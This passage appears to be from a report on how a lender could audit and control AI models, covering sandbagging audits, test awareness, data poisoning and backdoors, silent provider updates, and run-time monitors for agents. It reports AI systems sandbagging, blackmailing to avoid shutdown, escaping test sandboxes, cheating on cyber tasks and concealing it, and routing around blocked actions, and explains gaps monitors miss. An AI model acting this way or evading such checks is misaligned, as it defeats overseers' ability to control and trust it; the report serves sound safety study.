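False alarms were a problem even when the auditor was given both the politician and the condition. Petri got loyal-looking answers from the smallest trained model in 40% of conversations, but from the same model before training in 70%. Each sample had only 20 conversations, but the results show why an audit needs to compare the trained model's answers with those of the same model before training, or with its answers about a different politician.

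An auditor who doesn't know whom the model might favour could test every plausible beneficiary under every plausible condition. With 200 beneficiaries, 50 conditions and 20 conversations per combination, that would take 200,000 conversations. A lender has fewer beneficiaries to worry about than a government does. It could test thoroughly whether its model favours particular insurers, employers or neighbourhoods, and a clean result would be reassuring about the names on its list.

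### Models that behave differently under test

Outside testing assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. But a model that recognizes it is being tested may behave differently. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and behaves well whenever it does. Only about 30 of the lender's 3,000 clean tests would then show how it ordinarily behaves, and the lender wouldn't know which 30. By the same formula as before, the model could be failing on up to about 10% of real applications, instead of 0.1%.

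In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a contest at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, to see whether experts could catch models sandbagging, or concealing what they can do. One team trained five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but some had distracting habits, such as switching languages. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, varying prompts and examining activations.

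The second team classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and labeled all three honest models as sandbaggers. After another 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct example from the relevant test restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. Taylor and colleagues warn that models locked with a password may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of their own goals. The contest had only one team of auditors and a few models, so it can't establish a general detection rate. But it shows that experts with access to a model's internals can do badly when somebody is trying to fool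 them.

A developer can try to suppress a model's awareness of tests. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) discusses work in which Anthropic did this by adjusting Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations, and a simple adjustment worked better than complex methods. The lender can't adjust the activations of a hosted model, but it can make its tests hard to recognise. If it replays real loan files in their usual format, the model has few clues that nobody will act on its answer. Checking a sample of live decisions avoids the problem altogether, but only finds errors after applicants have received their decision letters.

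### Screening the training data

Training data may reveal a disposition that tests of the finished model miss. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 random conversations from each of their training sets and rate how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5. In a set where 12.5% of the conversations were poisoned, 5 of the 7 that got the top rating were poisoned. In a set where 3.125% were poisoned, 1 of the 3 with the top rating was. Finding one poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation, so for these models, screening the data clearly worked better than questioning the model.

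The numbers are tiny, though, and they don't measure what share of the poisoned conversations the screen caught. A random 100 conversations from the first set should contain about 12 poisoned ones, so probably fewer than half of those got the top rating. The poisoned conversations were also easy to recognise, because in each one the assistant encouraged someone to do something extreme. But data that taught a model to score one kind of applicant lower might look like ordinary loan files.

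Training data can look harmless to a content filter and still misalign a model, as earlier studies found and *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) confirmed. In its experiments, training a model on a false statement misaligned it more if the model still believed the truth afterwards. Two datasets contained the same false statement, and the researchers saw no difference in harmful content between them, yet one misaligned the model more than the other. The misalignment was broad enough for standard tests to detect after training. Misbehaviour that appears only under certain conditions would be much harder to detect, and the researchers expect the data that causes it to look just as harmless.

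Screening one dataset at a time can also miss a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that the same examples can be harmless in one training set and create a backdoor in another. In one experiment, 5,000 poisoned examples had no visible effect on their own. When the researchers mixed in 100,000 clean ones, the model responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned a particular name and to no other prompts, even though none of the training examples contained any German.

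The proposed explanation is that the poisoned examples alone provide no signal linking the hidden trait to the name, because the name appears in all of them. Clean examples of the same task without the name provide the contrast. The effect also occurred with a harmful trait, though less strongly. Adding clean data raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7% when the trigger was present and left it unchanged under an ordinary prompt.

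These were small models, and nobody knows how often this happens by accident. But a developer who checks a suspect dataset by training a model on it alone could wrongly clear it, so the developer also has to test models trained on the full mixture. The lender can't run these tests because the developer never shares the training data.

### Training for good behaviour

A developer can also try to make bad dispositions less likely. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied how to keep Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, but this cut its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about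 3%.

Training worked better with a different kind of data, conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and the model gives careful advice. The model did as well on the test after training on this set as after training on a set of test-like dilemmas 28 times as large, and this set also improved its results on a separate, broader audit. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's constitution (its statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about AI systems that act well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Gains from this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

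Training on dilemmas like those in the test lowered the test score without reducing misbehaviour on the separate audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Kutasov and colleagues call the approach risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect while barely reducing it.

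A low failure rate in a developer's report is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also says whether it trained the model on similar cases. Success on known problems also calls for caution. AI agents at Anthropic have found training methods that reduce ten common failures, including deception and sycophancy, but researchers could already measure all ten.

Better training hasn't ended misbehaviour, at Anthropic or elsewhere. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up unauthorised actions. Some training carries over to new situations, but developers have to test to find out which training does, and they can test only the situations they think of.

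### Can the developer give assurance?

The developer has most of the evidence that the lender lacks, including the training data, the weights, the model's activations and copies of the model from before and after each stage of training. It can test for sandbagging by retraining the model. It also knows which tests resemble the training data, and it could choose to share what it knows with the lender.

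That still isn't enough to rule out a hidden disposition. Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic's audits can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own. The evidence from models' written reasoning may also be getting weaker. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Both developers will have to rely more on tools that read activations, which had mixed results in the experiments with planted behaviours.

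The lender also has to decide whether it trusts the developer. If it doesn't, more test results from the developer won't help much, because a dishonest developer could leave out the bad ones or plant a backdoor that its own tests avoid. An independent auditor would have to check how the training was done. If the lender does trust the developer, it can ask for narrower, verifiable statements about which data the developer screened and how, whether it trained on cases like those in its published tests, and what it did about evaluation awareness. These would justify more confidence than a clean result from the lender's own 3,000 files, even though none of them covers every condition.

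In the meantime, leaving the decision to a scorecard would limit the damage a hidden disposition could do, but the model could still distort the facts it extracts for the scorecard.

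## Can a customer keep behaviour stable when the provider changes the model?

A customer can keep a model's weights the same by asking for a fixed version, but only until the provider retires it, often little more than a year after release. The customer can't freeze the software the provider runs around the weights, and usually can't prove which version answered a particular request. The replacement model may be more accurate overall but still fail on cases the old version got right.

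A lender that tests a model in January and relies on it in June must therefore be able to notice a change to the model, refuse it, prove which version made a decision, and move to a new version without breaking anything.

### What can change behind one name

The model name in the lender's request refers to a whole system, and the provider can change any part of it. It can train the weights further, or store them at lower numerical precision, which makes the model cheaper to run but can alter its answers. It can edit the system prompt, adjust the safety filters or route some requests to a different model. New chips or new software for running the model can also affect the output.

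*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) calls a change silent if it affects behaviour and the provider hasn't disclosed it for a named version and date. Some changes are accidents or sabotage. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which users of X got a version of Grok with an altered system prompt. xAI, which develops Grok, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) reports that routing errors at Anthropic affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025.

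The same model can also differ from one seller to another. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure adds content filters to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own service doesn't have them. Together AI, which runs open models for customers, states the precision at which it serves OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but its competitor Groq, which serves the same weights, does not.

### Noticing a change

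Rerunning a large test set every hour would be expensive. Chauvin and colleagues send the model a single letter, "x", and ask for one token back, along with the log probabilities of the likeliest candidates. These numbers fluctuate even when nobody has changed anything, partly because the provider processes requests in batches whose contents vary. The method therefore compares averages:

1. Collect the log probabilities from, say, 10 requests before the suspected change and 10 after it.
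2. For each candidate token, average the values in each group.
3. Take the absolute difference between each token's two averages, then average those differences over all the tokens. The result is S.
4. Pool the 20 requests, split them at random into two groups of 10, and calculate S again. Repeat this many times.
5. Count the share of random splits that give an S at least as large as the real one. This share is the p-value, and a very small one means that chance is an unlikely explanation.

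In symbols, with n candidate tokens and ā for an average,

S = (1/n) × Σ |ā(before) − ā(after)|.

Suppose two candidates have averages of −0.40 and −1.20 before and −0.55 and −1.00 after. Then S = (0.15 + 0.20)/2 = 0.175. If 3 of 1,000 random splits give an S of 0.175 or more, the p-value is 0.003.

Chauvin and colleagues tried this on 290 altered copies of five small open models. The detection score in the table is the chance that comparing the original with an altered copy gives a larger difference than comparing the original with itself, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs are for hourly monitoring of one endpoint (one model at one provider) at GPT-4.1's prices.

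| Method | What it sends each time | Detection score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | One letter | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra test | 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of longer answers | 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The researchers then monitored 189 commercial endpoints hourly for over four months and identified 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, and none occurred on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. The providers haven't confirmed the changes. When they asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

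Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a large reseller, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for detecting model changes that needs only text. It uses the temperature setting, which controls how randomly the software picks each token. At temperature zero the software picks the most likely token, so a prompt normally gets the same first token every time. But for some prompts two tokens are almost tied, and tiny variations in the computation decide which one appears. Even a small change to the model tends to break the tie, so one of the two tokens stops appearing.

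To find such prompts, the researchers send many short ones three times each and keep those that get more than one answer. They record 50 reference answers to each of five prompts, then compare them with three new answers at each check. Hourly monitoring costs about $2.20 a year, again at GPT-4.1's prices, and scores 0.90 for detection. The closest competing method that used only text cost $67 and scored 0.88.

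In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, the method flagged eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog recording that the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion.

The lender may not be able to use either method. OpenAI's newest models don't return log probabilities while they reason, and the lender never sees the first token because OpenAI hides the raw reasoning. Newer Claude models return an error if a customer changes the temperature, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

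The remaining option is to test the model on the lender's own files. Suppose the lender runs 500 old applications twice in January and gets different decisions on 20 of them. If the system hasn't changed, a June run should differ from a January run on roughly 11 to 29 files. If it differs on 45, something has probably changed. This test costs more than sending "x", but it measures the decisions that the lender cares about.

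A detected change doesn't mean the model got worse. Both of the cheaper methods test only whether two sets of outputs come from the same source, and log-probability tracking can detect a single step of extra training, which might not affect any applicant. On one endpoint, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer.

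The tests can also miss changes that matter. If a provider sends only long prompts to a cheaper model, a test that sends "x" won't detect the switch. A provider could also recognise monitoring requests and treat them differently, though Chauvin and colleagues note that getting caught doing this would hurt its reputation more than an undisclosed update would. The lender should therefore rerun its loan files after an alarm, and occasionally even when there hasn't been one.

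### Refusing a change

The simplest protection is to request a snapshot, which is a fixed version of a model with its own identifier. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a new snapshot. DeepSeek kept the alias "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. OpenAI's alias "chat-latest" follows the newest model in ChatGPT. When OpenAI updated the alias on 7 October 2026, the company recommended the GPT-6 family for production use instead.

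In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall published the Silent Updates Scorecard, which rates nine model providers on 29 questions about what they disclose. All nine offer model names that include a version or date. Five document a snapshot that customers can pin, and two publish which snapshot each alias currently refers to. Eight publish changelogs, but only two flag changes that affect safety. One person did the scoring and a co-author checked the evidence. The scores cover only public disclosure, so a provider with a low score may still manage its updates carefully in private.

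Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* not to update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID, and to give each new version a new ID. The promise doesn't cover the request router, the safety classifiers or the software that picks tokens, and Anthropic says that updates to these occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. A difference that is minor on average could still matter to the lender. For example, if a new safety classifier blocked files that mention a medical condition, the applicants concerned would get a different result even though the weights hadn't changed.

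Snapshots also expire. The notice periods vary widely:

| Model | Notice given | Shutdown | Length of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months |
| OpenAI GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months |
| Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 days |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 days |
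| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | None yet | Not before 9 November 2027 | At least 60 days |

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and at least three months for specialised models. Notice for previews may be only two weeks, and any of these periods can be shorter if safety or compliance requires it. OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which seems to fall short of its promise, and it gives no reason in its list of retirements.

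A lender that starts using a recent model snapshot in January can normally expect to still have access to it in June. But if an applicant disputes a refusal two years later, the lender may be unable to rerun the file on the version used for the decision.

Anthropic says it retires models to free up capacity for new ones. It has committed to preserving the old weights and hopes to make past models available again at some point. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity so that customers can keep using a model after its shutdown. Whether an old version keeps running therefore depends mainly on cost and the provider's willingness.

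Providers can also reverse a decision to retire a model. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had brought GPT-4o back to ChatGPT after some paying users said they needed more time to switch. It retired the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

### Proving which version answered

When the lender requests a snapshot, the reply usually includes the model's name, but the provider writes that name itself. None of the nine providers in the Scorecard lets outsiders verify that the system answering their requests is the one in its published safety evaluation.

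Most evaluations don't identify the snapshot they tested. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 describes "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers could request "gpt-5-2025-08-07". Anthropic comes closest. It says it ran its evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7 on the final released snapshot, but some dangerous-capability results are the highest scores from several internal versions. Abraham and Bucknall therefore give it only partial credit for tying its evaluation to a fixed version.

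Replicate, a company that hosts models, has a stronger system. It identifies each version by a content hash, a string of characters calculated from the files. Changing a single bit of the files changes the hash. Customers can still request old versions by their hashes, so an auditor can record the hash of the version it tested, and the lender can request that exact version later. Providers could therefore tie an evaluation to a fixed version, but the lender still has to trust the host to run the files that the hash identifies.

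Cryptography could remove some of the need for that trust. One system, zkLLM, produces a mathematical proof that an output came from a particular model without revealing the weights. But each proof takes several minutes for a model with 13 billion weights, which is far too slow for a busy service. A newer method, TOPLOC, takes much less computation. Both need the provider's cooperation, so the lender can't add them from outside.

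Proof matters even more if the lender buys access through a reseller. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) examines whether resellers replace the requested model with a different, often cheaper one without telling customers. The lender could compare the reseller's answers with those from the developer's own service. A clear mismatch would be good evidence of a substitution.

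A match is weaker evidence, because a less capable model can be trained to imitate the telltale answers of a stronger one, using a method cited in *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026). The paper also notes that watching tied prompts reveals a change from a baseline but doesn't show which model the baseline was.

Contracts can also make it harder for customers to check whether a model's behaviour has changed. Six of the nine providers in the Scorecard either restrict benchmarking or restrict competing uses in terms broad enough to discourage it. Cohere has the highest percentage score for transparency, yet its terms forbid using the service for benchmarking.

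### When a better model breaks things

Retirement eventually forces the lender to move. Suppose the old version decides 900 of 1,000 test files correctly and the new one 920, so accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. The two versions might compare like this:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
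| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The new version corrects 70 errors but makes 50 new ones, so 5% of all files go from right to wrong. Most of its 80 errors are in files that the old version handled correctly. Loan officers may have learned to double-check the old version's weak spots, such as seasonal workers, but the new errors could easily be elsewhere.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) measured these reversals in real updates of small open models. The table covers MMLU-Pro (difficult multiple-choice questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). "Reversals" is the share of the old version's right answers that the new version got wrong.

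| Update | MMLU-Pro accuracy, points | MMLU-Pro reversals | GSM8K accuracy, points | GSM8K reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | +2.1 | 29.3% | +3.1 | 2.6% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 29.1% | +4.8 | 8.1% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | +1.8 | 28.3% | +12.7 | 23.6% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | +8.2 | 27.4% | +9.2 | 4.2% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 | 24.7% | +35.6 | 4.9% |

In the Qwen3 update, 365 of 1,245 right answers on MMLU-Pro became wrong, although overall accuracy rose. The rates on MMLU-Pro probably overstate the problem for a lender using a leading model. The tested models had only 7 to 9 billion weights, and the old versions got most of the questions wrong, so some of their right answers were probably lucky guesses. On multiple-choice tests, the reversals were concentrated on questions the old version had been unsure about. Reversals can be rare when the old version is already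 good at the task, as they were on GSM8K.

A customer could keep both versions and send risky cases to the old one. Sheng and Lu tested this in three settings, sending the riskiest 10% of questions to the old version. Accuracy clearly rose in one setting, by 1.8 points, and hardly changed in the other two, because the old version got some questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly. The customer can no longer do this once the provider retires the old version.

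### Training against reversals

A developer can train the new version to make fewer reversals. Positive-congruent training, which researchers introduced for image classifiers in 2021, adds a penalty for departing from the old model, with extra weight on examples that the old model got right. In simplified form, training minimises

ordinary loss + λ × distance from the old model's outputs.

The number λ sets the weight given to agreement with the old model. Reversals persist if λ is too low, but the new model may also copy the old one's mistakes if it's too high. Another group applied the idea to language models the same year. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), they started with a limit on the rate of reversals, then relaxed it into a similar penalty for departing from the old model.

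Apple's MUSCLE (2024) trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make a new language model more compatible with the old one. Another method from 2024 blends the weights of models. *RAGFlip* (2026) describes this blending as a way to reduce reversals while keeping the gains from an update.

A more recent successor, *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), covers image classifiers that learn new categories. Adding categories can shrink the margin between the right category's score and the runner-up's, and a slight shift can then turn a right answer wrong. The method trains the new model to preserve those margins.

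All this work used image classifiers and fairly small language models, so it's weak evidence about how well a leading developer could do. A developer can penalise reversals only on examples it has, and it doesn't have the lender's files. Training on general examples might reduce reversals on loans too, but the lender would have to test that.

The lender could try to train an adapter on its own files if the provider allowed it. But from 6 January 2027, OpenAI won't let even existing customers start new training jobs on its self-serve platform.

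### Testing before the switch

Even without the developer's help, the lender can refuse a version that fails its tests. Chishti and colleagues call this a compatibility gate. The customer writes down what the model must do, groups its tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause, and blocks an update that misses the threshold in any group. In their example of a coding assistant, at least 95% of the database code must pass its tests, all structured output must follow the required format, and no code may fail a security check.

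A lender's gate might require every refusal letter to contain a permitted reason, and might limit reversals to 2% of files, both overall and in each main group of applicants. The new version in the earlier example would fail because it reverses 5%, despite its higher average accuracy. The lender should run the old version twice before attributing all 50 reversals to the update. If 15 right decisions turn wrong between those two runs, the update accounts for only about 35.

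Chishti and colleagues tried their approach with 25 coding prompts on several Claude models. Database and login code stayed fairly stable across models, but tasks with structured output often failed. One model generated JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its answers in extra data. In another test, database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed one the next. The researchers suspect an unannounced change, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so the difference could be due to chance. They also chose their thresholds by intuition.

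The gate should also cover the lender's own updates. *RAGFlip* studies what happens when a company replaces its retriever, the component that finds documents for the model to read. A retriever that is better on average can do worse on some queries.

Even with better tests, a gate can't stop a silent update, because the new behaviour is already live when the lender measures it. It also can't postpone a retirement. If every replacement fails, a customer with 60 days' notice has only that long to change its prompts, find another provider or go back to manual decisions.

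### Do frozen versions freeze security flaws?

Providers have a good reason not to freeze a model completely. Attackers keep finding new ways around its safeguards, and it can't be trained to resist them if its weights never change. The EU's new liability rules also give manufacturers a reason to supply necessary safety updates.

Anthropic's arrangement is a partial solution, because Anthropic can improve the safety classifiers while the weights stay fixed. The lender can also update its own filters. Changing the weights is less targeted. Log-probability tracking could usually detect one step of extra training from the model's answer to a one-letter prompt unrelated to that training, so a security fix made by changing the weights might also shift some loan decisions.

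But filters can't repair every flaw. If researchers discover that a snapshot marks down applicants from one region, a filter that reads one application at a time could not easily detect the unfair refusals. The lender should then want to replace that snapshot quickly, even if doing so reverses some decisions.

Security can therefore justify patching a model quickly or retiring it early, but it rarely justifies keeping the change secret. A provider worried about helping attackers can publish the date of the change and the component involved, and withhold the details until customers are safe.

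### What a commitment can settle

A commitment from the provider would give the lender most of what it needs to refuse changes and prove which version it used. Abraham and Bucknall propose that providers log every change to system prompts, filters, routing and similar components within a fixed period, and repeat their safety evaluations when a change substantially alters what the model can do or refuses to do. The lender could also ask for a hash of each version, longer notice, and paid access to retired snapshots for disputed decisions. Anthropic, Replicate, Together AI and OpenAI already provide parts of this, and none of it requires a different kind of model.

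Moving to a new version is harder to settle by contract. Longer notice gives the lender more time to find the 50 new errors in its 1,000 files, but doesn't reduce their number. The provider could promise a maximum rate of reversals, but to keep that promise it would probably have to train the model on examples close enough to the lender's files.

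## Which agent actions escape checks at run time?

Run-time checks are much less effective against actions whose harm isn't visible in the action itself, and they can't stop actions that never pass through them. They can rule out some other actions completely, whichever version of the model is running. For example, if a lender's agent can refund application fees, a program between the agent and the payment system can limit refunds to $500 a day. The program doesn't have to predict what the model will do, because it can stop each refund before the money moves.

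### What a run-time monitor can guarantee

A tool-call gateway is one kind of run-time monitor, a program that can stop each action an agent is about to take. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that pauses each tool call, works out the state that would result and checks it against the policy. If the policy allows it, the call goes ahead and the monitor saves the new state. If not, the monitor blocks the call, keeps the old state and sends the agent an explanation so it can try something else.

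To enforce the refund limit, the monitor only has to store the day's total. If the agent has refunded $460 and requests another $60 refund, the new total would be $520, which is over the limit, so the monitor blocks the call. If several agents share the limit, the monitor must handle their requests one at a time. Otherwise two requests for $40, each checked against the same $460, would both pass and bring the total to $540.

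The monitor can catch blocked recipients just as easily, by comparing the address on an outgoing letter with the one in the applicant's file. It enforces required approvals by holding each refusal letter until a loan officer has approved it. It should tie each approval to the exact text, so that an edited letter needs a new approval. These guarantees hold even if the model has a hidden disposition with a rare trigger, because the monitor blocks the action whatever caused it.

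Amer and colleagues, who proved that an exact output guard needs a decidable policy, have a matching theorem for monitors. A trace is the list of actions an agent has performed so far, and Bad is the set of forbidden traces. Once a trace is in Bad, every continuation of it is too, so later good conduct can't undo a violation. An exact monitor stops the agent just before a permitted trace would become a forbidden one, and never at any other time. The theorem is that

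an exact monitor exists ⇔ Bad is decidable.

If an algorithm can decide whether a trace belongs to Bad, the set of forbidden traces, the monitor can add the proposed action to the trace and run the algorithm on the result. Conversely, anyone with an exact monitor, which stops all forbidden traces and no permitted ones, can test whether a trace is forbidden by feeding it to the monitor one action at a time and checking whether the monitor lets it finish. If Bad is undecidable, every monitor that catches all violations also prevents infinitely many permitted traces from finishing.

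A rule that names forbidden actions always passes this test, so a monitor can stop file deletions that no guard could predict in every case from a program's text. The monitor loses this advantage when the harm is in what a message says. It can detect that the agent is about to send a letter, but it then has to classify the letter, which is the same problem an output filter has.

The theorem builds on work from 2000. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered mechanisms that watch a program's steps and end the program if it is about to break the policy, and proved that they can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a rule that something bad never happens. Each violation must show up after a finite number of steps, and nothing that follows can repair it. In symbols, if P(τ) means that the run τ is acceptable,

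not P(τ) ⇒ not P(τσ), for every continuation σ.

Whether a run satisfies a safety property must also depend on that run alone, so some rules a lender would care about are not safety properties. For example, the lender may want an applicant's religion to have no influence on what the agent does. The monitor can observe the applicant's religion and a refusal in a single run. It cannot observe what the agent would have done if the religion had been different, which determines whether the religion influenced the refusal. Schneider concludes that no monitor of this kind can exactly enforce a ban on such flows of information. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as never letting the agent see the applicant's religion, but the lender would then have to remove everything else that reveals it, including donations on a bank statement.

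Schneider also pointed out that some safety properties have no monitor. Later researchers added the condition that a computer must be able to carry out the monitor's test, and Amer and colleagues adopt this condition. Other researchers made monitors more powerful. Ray notes that a monitor that can suppress actions and reinsert them later enforces a larger class of policies than one that can only stop the program.

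### Effects that come later

The lender's agent can add notes to a customer's file. It writes "income unstable" about a seasonal worker, and a year later another program reads the note and cuts the worker's credit limit. The monitor allowed the note, which was harmless by itself, and doesn't cover the program that cut the limit.

A better design outside the model can close much of this gap. Amer and colleagues observe that if a monitor also covers the later action, the problem is again one of blocking a named action. The lender could put the credit-limit program behind the same gateway and refuse any cut that isn't based on verified figures. It could also restrict the agent's notes to a fixed list of codes.

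This works less well when an action's effects occur outside the company. A refusal letter that overstates the importance of debt might lead an applicant to sell a car to pay off a loan that had little to do with the decision. Monitors can't detect that sale, so somebody has to judge the letter's likely effect before it goes out. If there are too many letters for the staff to read, the lender depends on the model's own judgement.

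### Harmless steps that do harm together

The agent is allowed to read applicants' files and send letters. If it reads one applicant's file and then puts that person's salary in a letter to another applicant, each step is permitted. A monitor that checks calls one by one will miss this, but one that keeps a record of earlier calls can catch it.

A monitor can need very little memory. Schneider's example is a rule against sending any message after reading a file, which takes only two states. The monitor starts in "nothing read", moves to "something read" when the program first reads a file, and from then on blocks every message.

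That rule would stop the lender's agent from working, since it has to read a file before it can write about it. The monitor needs a record of which information could have gone into which letter. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, a monitor that records messages, tool calls and their results, and links each event to the earlier ones it may depend on. It checks every proposed action against rules in Datalog, a language in which the check always reaches an answer. *VIGIL* (2026) also checks rules about the whole run, such as that one step must come before another or that certain data must never reach a certain place.

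With links like these, the lender could forbid any letter that may depend on another applicant's file. But the links show only possible influence. If the agent has read two applicants' files in one conversation, everything it writes afterwards could depend on both, so the rule would block every later letter. The lender can avoid this by starting a new session for each applicant.

Combinations of actions that nobody thought to forbid are harder to catch. An agent with 20 tools has 3.2 million (20⁵) possible sequences of five calls, while one with six tools has 7,776, ignoring the inputs to each call. This is one argument for giving each program only the access its task requires, a principle called least privilege that Schneider traces to a 1975 paper. The lender's agent could have access to one application at a time, lose that access when the file closes, and draft refusals without being able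 to send them.

Many users complain that agents do more than anyone asked. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. A language model classified 43.4% of them as overeagerness and 17.2% as destructive actions, with some reports in both categories. Nobody has verified the reports, and people who have had trouble are more likely to post, so the figures don't measure how often agents overreach. The reports describe the kind of trouble that narrower permissions could prevent.

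### Actions the monitor never sees

The monitor theorem assumes that the monitor observes every action and can stop it. That assumption fails if an employee of the lender connects the agent to a personal mailbox to save time, because letters from that mailbox don't pass through the gateway. It can also fail if the lender uses tools that run on the provider's servers. If the provider carries out the agent's web searches, the lender may see a search only after it has happened. Ray cites earlier work that distinguishes actions a monitor can control from those it can only observe.

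Closing this gap takes ordinary security engineering. The lender should remove every password and network connection that the agent could use without going through the gateway, and check regularly that nobody has added a new one. An agent with no access to the mailbox can't send letters from it, however the developer trained the model.

Such barriers do fail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, escaped their offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. In October, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported gaps in the system OpenAI had been using to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models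 at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

An agent's behaviour affects how much the barriers around it are tested. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026) describes how the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and the agents tried other commands instead. An agent that stops and reports the block is less likely to find a mistake in the lender's set-up.

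### What the approving officer sees

A monitor can guarantee that no refusal letter goes out without a loan officer's approval, but it can't guarantee that the officer knows what the agent did. The agent might write that the applicant ignored two requests for payslips when the agent had sent only one. If the officer then approves the refusal, the monitor lets the letter through.

The lender can fix the problem in this example by taking the facts on the approval screen from the gateway's log, which shows one request. This works for anything the log records, but not for the agent's opinion that a payslip looks forged or its summary of a 40-page bank statement. Unless the officer opens the document, they need the agent to report these honestly.

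Checks that rely on reading an agent's reasoning or questioning it afterwards can miss rule-breaking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its tests of models' cyber skills, which it defined as going outside the permitted scope or doing something the rules explicitly banned. It did not prompt any model to cheat. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, each of the five models cheated in between 7.8% and 14.1% of its 475 runs. When the researchers asked the models about it afterwards, they admitted doing wrong less than half the time. CyberScoop quotes the institute as finding that the models often didn't mention the cheating in their written reasoning. The true rates may be higher, because another model counted the cases and could have missed some.

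Records outside the agent's control are more useful than the agent's own account of what it did. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent exceeded its authority and deceived someone. In five cases, the agent took active steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent took effective steps to disable a monitor or erase the evidence from its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every case.

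Somebody still has to find the evidence. 杨 (2026), in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, describes a test of this from Meta, with 169 logs of AI agents doing research. The logs average 264 commands, of which typically only one is a cheat. The best of the models tested, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 for locating the cheating commands, and all but one of the others scored below 53. The score, called F1, combines precision (the share of flagged commands that really are cheats) with recall (the share of cheats that the model flags):

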